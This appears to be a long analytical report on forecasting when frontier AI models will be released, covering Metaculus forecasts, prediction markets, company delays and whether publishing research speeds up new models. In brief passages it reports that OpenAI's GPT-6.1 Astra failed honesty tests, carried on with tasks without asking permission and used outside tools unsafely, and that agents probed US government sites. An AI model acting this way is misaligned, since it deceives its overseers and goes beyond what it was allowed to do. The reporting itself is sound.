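These terms give different dates for GPT-6. The loosest would probably have been met on 3 September 2026, when selected organisations got Astra. Polymarket's terms took at least a day longer to meet. On 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was reaching Business customers and those on the $100 and $200 monthly plans. People on the $20 plan, presumably most subscribers, had to wait longer, so the strictest terms give an even later date. The dates for Astra were only a few days apart, but for Anthropic's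 Mythos class, the loosest terms and Polymarket's would have given dates nine weeks apart.

A track record built only from scored questions can also leave out forecasts that were wrong. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) collected forecasts from 37 people, with a median of 21 August 2022. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before GPT-4 came out, so nobody lost points even though the median was nearly seven months too early.

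### GPT-5 came later than expected and GPT-6 came earlier

In an early forecast for GPT-5, Metaculus (2023) asked when the model would arrive, given whether a damaging deepfake made the front page of a major news source in 2023. When the deepfake question closed and forecasting stopped, the median was 25 August 2024, with an interquartile range of 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025. The deepfake condition has little to do with OpenAI's schedule, so these dates probably reflect what forecasters expected in general, though a side question like this tends to attract fewer forecasters than the main one.

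GPT-5 came out eleven and a half months after that median and six months after the upper quartile. The forecasters gave a 25% probability to dates after 10 February 2025 and 6.3% to dates after 15 May 2026. Interpolating smoothly between these figures gives about a 15% chance of a release on or after the actual date.

A user, exmateriae, opened *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) two weeks after GPT-5's release. Metaculus displayed the question's forecast beside the older GPT-5 questions, and copies of those pages show how the forecast moved that autumn.

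| Approximate date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Interquartile range | Median compared with 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 8 months too late |
| 24 October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 6 months too late |
| 8 November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 9 months too late |
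| 20 November 2025 | 18 | 19 March 2027 | 24 September 2026 to 20 October 2027 | 6½ months too late |

All four ranges began after Astra's launch, the last by only three weeks. Again, whether that last range counts as a miss depends on the wording, because the question's title doesn't specify who must have access. If only free ChatGPT users counted, the date would be 8 October 2026, which is inside the October range and the last November one.

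The median moved by about two months or more each time, but Metaculus had only 15 forecasters in September and H559's page listed only 18 in late November. In a group that small, one newcomer or one person's change of mind can move the forecast. The move from 9 March to 27 May is therefore very weak evidence about OpenAI. Two of the medians are also close to late May 2027, the date given by averaging the gaps between OpenAI's past releases, so some forecasters may have made a similar calculation. The forecasters' ranges were thirteen to fifteen months wide. The averaging method gave a wider range of twenty months, which did include September 2026.

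GPT-5 arrived later than the median forecast and GPT-6 arrived earlier, which makes the errors hard to learn from. After GPT-5, a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that crowds underestimate delays and added a year to their medians. Adding GPT-5's delay to the October median for GPT-6 would have moved it to February 2028 and increased the error from six months to more than seventeen.

Two misses also don't show that the crowd's ranges were badly calibrated. Well-calibrated ranges of this kind miss half the time, so the ranges for two independent questions would both miss a quarter of the time. (The four GPT-6 forecasts count as one miss because they have the same outcome.) If the ranges actually missed three times out of four, a standard test would need about two dozen independent questions to have a good chance of detecting it. OpenAI has released a new generation every one to three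 years, so questions about its main version numbers won't provide enough evidence for decades.

On the announcement question, which was open for almost two and a half years, Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 7.0 and a peer score of 59.2. Spreading probability evenly over all the permitted dates earns a baseline score of zero, so the crowd was on average only slightly better than that. It did very well on the peer score, which compares it with individual forecasters. Combining forecasts removed many individual mistakes, but for most of the time the question was open, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known much about the date.

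### Accuracy just before a launch

The final GPT-5 forecasts look much better. The 1,229 forecasters on the announcement question ended with a median of 14 August 2025 and an interquartile range of 30 July to 12 September. The 113 forecasters on the access question ended with a median of 12 August and a range of 3 August to 3 September, according to Metaculus. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so the medians were seven and five days late.

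Even these forecasts have oddities. The median date for public access was two days before the median for the announcement, although the public can hardly use a model before OpenAI announces it. A quarter of the probability in the announcement forecast was on dates up to 30 July, which had passed by the time GPT-5 came out. Some forecasters had probably stopped updating, so their old forecasts were still in the average.

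A forecast this accurate arrives too late for most publication decisions. In the earlier example, an author reports a flaw in March and the maintainers distribute a repair in May. She has to decide in March, and learning in late May that a strong model is a week away won't give the maintainers more time. By then the developer's staff have usually had the model for weeks, so someone may already have rediscovered the flaw independently. A last-minute date is useful for a flaw that a company can repair in a day on its own servers, or for a finished paper whose author can wait two weeks. Anything slower requires a forecast made three to twelve months ahead, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 give little reason to rely on those.

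### Markets, leaks and company hints

Prediction markets did well on GPT-6 in the last weeks before its release. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Yahoo Finance, gives Polymarket's prices on 19 August as 59% for a release by 15 September and 72% by 30 September. That implies a 13% chance for the second half of September and 28% for later dates. Traders on another market, Myriad, put the chance of a release in the week of 31 August to 6 September, when OpenAI launched Astra, at 39%. In July, traders had put the chance of GPT-6 by the end of September at about 78%, so they had useful information roughly two months ahead. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it was slowing the release for security reasons seems to have changed their minds only a little.

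However, these prices came from few people betting little money. Struct, a site that tracks such markets, listed 202 traders and about $10,000 of trading on one contract for GPT-6 by 30 September. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* shows an undated price of 21 cents, with only $10.64 traded in the previous 24 hours. A single bet of a few hundred dollars could move the price a lot in a market that small.

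Markets did worse on GPT-5, where they had to look further ahead. In September 2024, prices on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* implied a 43% chance of release before February 2025 and 62% before March, which put the median around 11 February. GPT-5 came out six months after that date. OpenAI released a new model that February but called it GPT-4.5, so some traders may have correctly predicted when its next large model would come out but expected it to be called GPT-5.

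The best-known leak about GPT-5 was also wrong about the date. Business Insider reported in 2024 that the model would be released that summer, and Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* let people bet on it. The report had good sources, including a chief executive who had seen a version of the model and called it "materially better". It also said that the model was still being trained and that the safety testing to follow had no fixed end. Those details were better evidence about the date than the summer prediction. A leak can be right that a model exists, or that outsiders have tried it, even when the release date it gives is a guess.

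Companies know more, but they say little until shortly before a launch. According to Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?*, OpenAI confirmed on 18 October 2025 that GPT-6 would not come out that year. The statement was reliable because OpenAI controls its own launches, but it ruled out only the next ten weeks, and Metaculus forecasters already put a three-quarters probability on a release after late September 2026. The most useful hint came in launch week, when OpenAI said that Astra would be out soon, according to Axios.

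A positive hint is less reliable than a negative one, because a company can still change its plans. OpenAI intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 29 September Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company had called off the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. An author who had rushed to publish before October would have done so for a launch that never happened. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, so the delay to the next Astra model was probably short.

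### Whether AI forecasters do better

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Choosing good bots still matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate test, which compares AI models with people who have an exceptionally good forecasting record. The institute last collected these people's forecasts in 2024, so its comparison relies partly on extrapolation.

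These results cover many kinds of question. On release dates, an AI forecaster has the same difficulty as a human one, because the plans that matter are inside the company. It also may not improve on a market price. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 reliably beat that price. The practical advantage of an AI forecaster is that it can redo its estimate every morning, which would avoid the old curves that seem to have affected the GPT-5 forecast. An AI forecaster is also cheap enough to use on questions too obscure to attract a crowd.

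### Asking about an ability instead of a name

The author with a paper on browser flaws has such a question, since she cares what a model can do, not what OpenAI calls it. Crowds have done reasonably well on some of these questions. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. The forecasters predicted scores at a fixed date one year ahead, which may be easier than predicting when a model will reach a given score. A small error in a score can mean an error of months in a date, as the trend lines for the Epoch Capabilities Index showed.

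The crowd's forecast was too late on a question that did ask for a date. *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and Aldred, 2023) had a median forecast of 16 November 2024 from 49 forecasters, but the answer was 13 May 2024, six months earlier. By contrast, a model named GPT-5 came out almost a year after the median of the early forecast. Someone who had waited for GPT-5 as the sign of a more accurate model would have been about fifteen months late. Ability questions are also slower to settle, because somebody has to run the tests and judge the results. Metaculus did not settle this one until 8 August, twelve weeks after the qualifying model came out.

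## Combining the estimates and testing how far the date moves

An average of release gaps, a trend in test scores and a Metaculus median can give three different dates for the same model. A forecaster can choose one date or average all three. The averaged date depends on the weights, and the range around it can easily be too narrow, even though averaging feels safer than choosing one. A calculation about GPT-3 shows both problems with simple numbers.

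### When people should have expected GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Two years later, an analyst studying how similar models had spread made three estimates of when experts would have expected such a model to arrive, if they had been asked just before hearing of GPT-3.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. Trend lines through the training compute of notable AI models reached that amount in June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 actually arrived. The estimate is probably late because the lines mostly describe the average notable model, and GPT-3 was among the most expensive.

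One estimate adjusted the compute trend to allow for large models, because models that used ten times as much compute as the trend were common. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, used about 1.1 × 10²³ calculations when the trend was at about 10²². The analyst therefore estimated that GPT-3 would arrive when the trend reached a tenth of its compute. The trend gave a date of late July 2020, two months after GPT-3 actually arrived.

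A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in the same direction about a year early. The analyst took this to mean an expected date of May 2021, 12 months after the actual date, although the remark was about GPT-3's influence, not when anyone expected it.

The analyst gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

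GPT-3 therefore came about 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Other choices give other answers:

| Estimates used | Months after May 2020 | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| All three, weighted 30/50/20 | 11 | April 2021 |
| All three, weighted equally | 13 | June 2021 |
| Compute trend alone | 25 | June 2022 |
| Compute trend with allowance, alone | 2 | July 2020 |
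| Researcher's remark alone | 12 | May 2021 |
| 30/50/20, leaving out the plain compute trend | 5 | October 2020 |
| 30/50/20, leaving out the trend with allowance | 20 | January 2022 |
| 30/50/20, leaving out the remark | 11 | April 2021 |

The answer is less solid than the equal-weights test suggests. Changing to equal weights moves it by only two months, but the single methods give estimates from 2 to 25 months, and both of those figures are outside the 90% interval. When each estimate is left out in turn, removing the tenfold allowance, which the analyst judged by eye from a chart, moves the answer by nine months.

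The interval is narrow because of how averaging treats errors. Each estimate had a margin of about 10 months either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin of the weighted average is

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 6.2 months

That gives the interval of 5 to 17 months. The analyst warned that the true interval should be wider, because the two compute estimates use the same data and the same trend. If the trend is wrong, both are wrong in the same direction. If their errors move exactly together, the interval becomes 3 to 19 months, and if the errors in all three estimates do, it becomes 1 to 21 months. The 10 months may also have been too small, because it was one standard deviation, which on a bell curve covers about 68% of outcomes when applied either way, not 90%.

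A worse problem remains even after allowing for correlation. A weighted average assumes that every method is an imprecise measurement of the same date. The plain compute trend, with its margin, gives a range of 15 to 35 months, while the version with the allowance gives at most 12 months. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one method is probably measuring something else.

A forecaster who thinks one method is right, but doesn't know which, should mix the probability curves instead of averaging the dates. The mixture gives the compute trend's curve a 30% chance of being right, the version with the allowance 50%, and the remark 20%. The mean is still 11 months, but the 90% interval now runs from about 6 months before May 2020 to 31 months after it. The interval is three times as wide as before, with the same inputs and weights. Mixing is usually better for a publication decision, because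 release gaps, compute and test scores measure different things.

### Changing one assumption at a time

To test a present-day forecast, the forecaster can write down every assumption, change one, recalculate the date, and restore that assumption before changing the next. This is much like leaving out one estimate.

Suppose an author has a result that she thinks becomes dangerous once an open-weight model scores 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten points above GPT-6 Astra. A general score is a rough stand-in for the ability she cares about, but it keeps the arithmetic short. She starts from Astra's score of 166 on 3 September 2026, assumes that the best closed models gain 14 points a year, and adds the average open-weight lag of four months:

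date = 3 September 2026 + (176 − 166)/14 years + 4 months = 22 September 2027

Each alternative below comes from a figure that somebody has measured, except for the score needed, which she simply varies by four points.

| Assumption | Changed to | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 in November | early May 2027 | 4½ months earlier |
| Growth: 14 points a year | 12.5 points | late October 2027 | 1 month later |
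| | 26.6 points (1.9 times as fast) | mid-May 2027 | 4 months earlier |
| Open-weight lag: 4 months | 34 days, as for DeepSeek-R1 | late June 2027 | 3 months earlier |
| | 8½ months, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro | early February 2028 | 4½ months later |
| Score needed: 176 | 172 | early June 2027 | 3½ months earlier |
| | 180 | early January 2028 | 3½ months later |

The open-weight lag moves the date most, over a span of seven and a half months. The score needed moves it over a span of seven months, and the growth rate, which forecasters argue about most, moves it over five.

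This ranking depends on the range she allows for each assumption. DeepSeek-R1's 34 days was an unusually short lag. If she considers only lags of four to seven months, the span falls to three months and the score needed becomes the largest source of uncertainty. An extreme range can make an assumption look important, so the ranges should be about equally plausible. A simple rule is to set each range so that she expects the true value to fall below it about one time in ten and above it about one time in ten.

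The score needed is also the assumption she can do most to test, by giving today's models a harmless version of the task and seeing how far they get. She can't find out by experiment how long open-weight developers will take to catch up.

The test also shows whether the uncertainty affects her decision. If the people who can fix her problem need until 1 June 2027, the central date of 22 September leaves them almost four months to spare. But starting from Fable 5.2 or assuming faster growth moves the date up to May, before the fix is ready. Her decision then depends on those two assumptions, and hardly at all on whether growth is 14 points a year or 12.5.

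Testing one assumption at a time misses how assumptions interact. Starting from Fable 5.2 brings the closed model's date forward by 140 days, and faster growth brings it forward by 124. Adding the two would put a closed model with a score of 176 at the end of August 2026, before Astra came out. Changing both assumptions together gives a date of about 8 December 2026, because only two points remain after Fable 5.2 and faster growth saves just 25 days on them. The two assumptions are also likely to be true together, since a real speed-up would explain Fable 5.2's high score. Recalculating with such pairs is therefore worth doing after the single changes, and here it gives an open-weight date of early April 2027, the earliest of all.

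### Decisions that no trend contains

None of these calculations accounts for a company or government deciding to go faster or slower. The analyst who studied GPT-3 thought it came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on compute than anyone else at the time. But OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, and the analyst estimated that it held the paper back about four months longer than it needed to. Without that delay, GPT-3 would have been about 15 months early instead of 11.

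In the autumn of 2026, companies announced several delays, and each affected a different arrival date.

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did poorly on honesty. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI dropped this version altogether and turned to later ones.

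*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the cancelled model's successor, to 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared. The release came 75 days after the first Astra, within the range of OpenAI's earlier gaps, so someone who saw only the dates would not notice the cancellation. Past release dates therefore already include some delays that outsiders cannot see, and adding a full extra delay to every forecast would count some of them twice.

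**Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January**, The Straits Times reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest part of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve safety and security, that no incident had caused it, and that it would last longer if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. The difference matters to a forecaster because a model due to start pretraining in January would not be released that month.

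The eventual release may also slip by less than six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research and expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The release could slip by more than six weeks if Anthropic extends the delay.

Two other delays at Anthropic do affect finished models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The first delay is relevant to an author worried about public access, and the second to one worried about independent rediscovery.

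*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible US legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. As Slashdot describes the proposal, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent a runaway cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

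The wait restricts one use of a model but not its sale, so it would not by itself postpone a launch. It would slow work on later models, but by less than the full wait for each one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were small because researchers in the simulation carried on with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse. That reason is more convincing than the exact figures, which come from one simulation of a future nobody has observed, and it suggests that adding 60 or 90 days to the date of every later model would be a mistake.

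A legal requirement is also uncertain. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Johnson reports that the leader of the House Democrats called AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority, but a bill would normally need the president's signature.

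Companies may have reasons for delaying a model beyond the ones they give. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, reports a suggestion that a slowdown could save research money and keep smaller rivals from catching up. If so, a delay might end when the finances change, regardless of the safety test results. Forecasters can rarely find out which reason matters more, so they should allow for a wider range of delay lengths than the company announces.

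### Including a delay as a probability

A common way to allow for delays is to add a few weeks to the forecast. This is wrong on most occasions, since the company either delays the release or doesn't. It is better to keep both possibilities:

P(out by t) = (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − d)

Here F(t) is the probability that the model would be out by date t if nobody held it back, p is the probability of a delay, and d is the length of the delay.

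Suppose a forecast based on release gaps gives a bell-shaped curve for a model's public launch, centred on 1 March 2027 with an interquartile range of six weeks. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of an eight-week delay, so the average delay is two weeks. The table compares the formula with a forecast that ignores delays and with two that shift the date by fixed amounts.

| Model is public by | Delay ignored | 25% chance of 8 weeks | Fixed shift of 2 weeks | Fixed shift of 8 weeks |
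|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 18% | 14% | 9% | under 1% |
| 1 March | 50% | 38% | 33% | 4% |
| 26 April | 96% | 85% | 91% | 50% |

The two-week shift has the right average but understates the chances of both an early and a late launch. It gives a 9% chance of a launch by 1 February, which should be 14%, and a 9% chance that the model is still unreleased on 26 April, which should be 15%. The eight-week shift is more dangerous for an author who needs time before the launch, because it would lead her to ignore the 14% chance of a launch by 1 February.

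The probability of a delay should rise the longer the model goes unreleased. A delayed model would still be unreleased on 29 March, four weeks after the expected date, 82% of the time, while a model on schedule would be unreleased only 18% of the time. If the model is still not out on that day, the chance that the company is holding it back therefore rises from the original 25% to about 60%.

Choosing p is the hard part. OpenAI is publicly known to have planned at least nine numbered versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2, not counting smaller models, and to have cancelled one of them, or 11%. Among the three Astra models, the share is 33%. The more recent Astra figure rests on very few cases, but conditions have changed. Condon reports that OpenAI halted training in September for the second time in three months and expects to "hit pause" again. About 25% seems reasonable for OpenAI's next large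 model, and a forecaster should also run the calculation with 10% and 40%. At 40%, the chance of a launch by 1 March falls from 38% to 31%, so for that date the exact value of p matters less than including it.

A pause in training shouldn't count as a delay to the next launch without further evidence. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported on 19 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Astra still came out two weeks later, on the date the average gap implied. 刘 (2026), in the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, explains why, reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. So p should be higher for a model two or three releases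 away than for one that has already finished training.

The example is about one company, but an author may care about the first model from *any* developer to reach some ability. Her date then moves much only if every leading developer is late. If three developers each had an independent 25% chance of a delay, all three would be late less than 2% of the time. While OpenAI was without GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But delays are not independent, because a serious incident can make several companies cautious at once and a law would bind them all. A small chance of government action can therefore matter more to this forecast than a large chance that one company misses its target.

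### Whether AI-assisted research shortens the gaps

Although delays push the dates later, AI systems that help build their successors could bring them forward, and some people at the companies think this is already happening. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast, but it had no decisive evidence that help from AI was the cause.

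Release dates can't settle the question. The six gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 varied by roughly half their average length. With gaps this irregular, a standard test would need about fifteen gaps before the change and fifteen after it to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of their average length. That would take more than three years of releases, during which much else would change. The two Astra models that OpenAI released were 75 days apart, which is longer than average, in the months when AI was supposed to be speeding up research. OpenAI's decision to cancel a model had lengthened that gap, so it isn't evidence against a speed-up.

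Faster research may not shorten the gaps between releases, because a company can use the saved time to improve each model and still launch every two months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher on Epoch AI's index than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier. At the trend of 14 points a year, the expected gain was under three points. One jump is weak evidence, especially since Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index around the same time, but it suggests that a speed-up would raise scores before it shortened the gaps.

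Doubling the speed of research also does not halve the time to the next model. Suppose a developer spends three months on experiments, three on the main training run and two on testing. If AI help halves only the time for experiments, the total falls from eight months to six and a half, or by 19%. Safety measures can use up part of that gain. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. But AI can also help with testing and with making the training run more efficient, so the total time could fall by more than 19%.

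A forecaster who adds the effect of AI help to the trend risks counting some of it twice. Epoch AI calculates its 14 points a year from the period since September 2024, and researchers were already using AI to write code during much of that time. The forecaster should therefore add only the effect of the *increase* in AI help. Nobody outside the companies can measure that increase well, and past data contain no example of a model that did most of the work on its successor. Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without people, though they may be able to soon.

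Until better evidence arrives, it makes sense to treat the speed-up, like a delay, as a separate scenario with its own probability instead of averaging the slower and faster growth rates. New scores can then change that probability. Starting from Astra's 166, growth of 14 points a year leads to about 173 on 1 March 2027, and growth 1.9 times as fast leads to about 179. That six-point difference is slightly more than the distance from Epoch AI's trend line to the upper edge of its 90% interval in September. By the spring, one or two record scores could begin to show which scenario is more likely, but the release dates would still fit either.

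## Estimating whether a publication brings the next model nearer

An author can't control most of what moves an arrival date, such as chip supply or a failed safety test. But if her paper helps people build AI models, publishing it may bring the next one forward, and the forecast date she relied on will then be slightly too late. The author with a paper on browser flaws can ignore this effect, because her result does not make a model easier to train. The effect matters for papers on training methods, data or the inner workings of models, and many of those papers aim to make AI safer.

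The effect of a paper is the difference between two dates:

time gained = arrival date without the paper − arrival date with it

After publishing, a researcher can observe only when the next model arrives with her result public. To estimate when it would have arrived otherwise, she has to ask what developers would have done if she had published nothing. They might have found the result themselves a month later, or built the model without it.

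### What rivals learned from GPT-3

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier made such estimates for GPT-3 and eight similar models. (He is also the analyst who put GPT-3 about 11 months ahead of expectations.)

In one of his smaller estimates, Cottier worked out how much computing a team copying GPT-3 could save because OpenAI had published the model's settings. Before a long training run, a developer has to choose settings such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model, and finding good ones takes trial runs. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that this search takes about 10% of a project's computing budget, while Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which makes 16%. The team could skip the search by using OpenAI's settings, but without them it could still have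 started from the settings in other papers. Cottier guessed that this alternative would halve the saving, to 8%, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%.

His estimates of time saved vary much more:

| What developers could learn or use | Who would have gained | Time saved (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's existence and abilities | Google and DeepMind | 6 months (1 to 18 months) |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
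| The same code | Meta | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Training code published over a year after the model | The leading developers | at most 1 month |

The six-month figure is the largest and among the least certain. Cottier could not tell whether Google and DeepMind had reacted to the paper, to the publicity or to what their staff had heard privately. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push, which suggests that it brought their work forward by a fairly short time. But the researcher at another lab thought GPT-3 had moved its competitors forward by about a year.

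Public interest in GPT-3 rose most after people began posting what they had made with it, some time after the paper came out. If OpenAI had offered access to the model without writing the paper, its rivals would probably still have learned that very large language models were worth the money.

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, and Meta were both trying to copy GPT-3. The code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks, a difference Cottier explains by the size and experience of the two teams. EleutherAI's mostly part-time members worked for about 14 months and Meta's team for about 11 weeks, so each would have saved between a seventh and a fifth of its time. Neither saving would have brought the next frontier model forward, because both teams were trying to match an old one, but outsiders could have been able to download a model as good as GPT-3 sooner.

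According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Outsiders had to wait 23 months for the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, and even then researchers had to apply for them. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips it needed. Cottier thinks it had lacked the insight that such models are useful and get predictably better with scale. Other groups mostly lacked computing power and people with experience of large training runs. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later. A paper can therefore help a developer at once if all it lacks is the idea, but other groups still have to get the computing power.

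Someone who followed only publications would have misjudged how quickly DeepMind caught up. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later. Cottier estimates that it held the paper back nine months longer than necessary.

Cottier acknowledges that much of this evidence is weak. He studied a few cases from one field, and many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition. The order of the estimates is easier to trust than their size, since it fits what each group had and lacked.

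### Converting a better method into days

An author with a new training method can make a rough estimate from the roughly fifteenfold yearly growth of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). If a method divides the compute needed for a given result by s, the most it can gain a developer is

time gained = ln(s) / ln(15) years

A method that saves 10% of the compute is worth 14 days, and one that cuts the compute to a third is worth almost five months. Savings that large are rare, but one came in 2022, when DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Rethink Priorities estimates that correcting this cut the compute needed to roughly a third.

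A developer gains the full amount only if it lacks the method, adopts it, and would not have found it before settling the design of its next training run. Suppose a researcher with the 10% method thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a leading developer lacks it, and a one-in-three chance that such a developer would adopt it in time. The expected gain is 14 days × 1/4 × 1/3, or about 1.2 days. For the threefold saving, a combined chance of only one in twenty still gives more than seven days. The researcher should therefore spend most of her effort judging whether her result could be one of the rare important ones, because the difference between a one-in-four and a one-in-three chance of adoption hardly matters for an ordinary paper.

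The gain is also temporary. If developers would have found the method by the summer anyway, the paper doesn't change the arrival date of a model whose training they plan in the autumn.

There is some evidence that methods matter less at the frontier than behind it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute, as measured by a single test, MMLU-Pro. Among smaller models, some developers matched others' performance with as little as 1/61 of the compute. A published method should therefore help a developer with few chips more than one with many. It may do more to bring forward an open-weight model that matches an existing frontier model than to bring forward the next frontier model.

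DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, shows how much a developer can take from others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 17 innovations in the model's first stage of training, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. It also doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have taken without the other twelve, or which of them mattered most.

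Even if each paper brings the next model forward by only a day, the field's papers together can bring it forward by months. If methods stopped improving and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 17 months instead of 10. Published papers account for only part of that seven-month difference, because companies also develop methods in private.

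How much a paper reveals also matters. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation as a mixture of small refinements to the best existing solution and larger leaps. People can refine the best solution only if they can see it, so in this model disclosure speeds up progress mainly by allowing more refinements. A paper that reports a new record without explaining it should help rivals less than one that includes the full method. But GPT-3 shows that the record alone can be enough to help rivals who doubt that an approach is worth trying.

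### Companies publish less, but their models give more away

In 2022, Cottier expected with 70% confidence that the three leading language model developers would publish less on average, and they have. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that leading companies were asking staff to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

In April 2025, the Financial Times described new research restrictions at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that Google was holding "strategic" papers for six months, and ITdaily's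 *Gemini Above All* reports that it was blocking some papers entirely. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the 2017 Transformer paper today. That paper introduced the design OpenAI built its GPT models on.

Companies also reveal less about finished models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average company scored 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, but disclosure clearly fell in some cases. Meta, for example, published no technical report for Llama 4.

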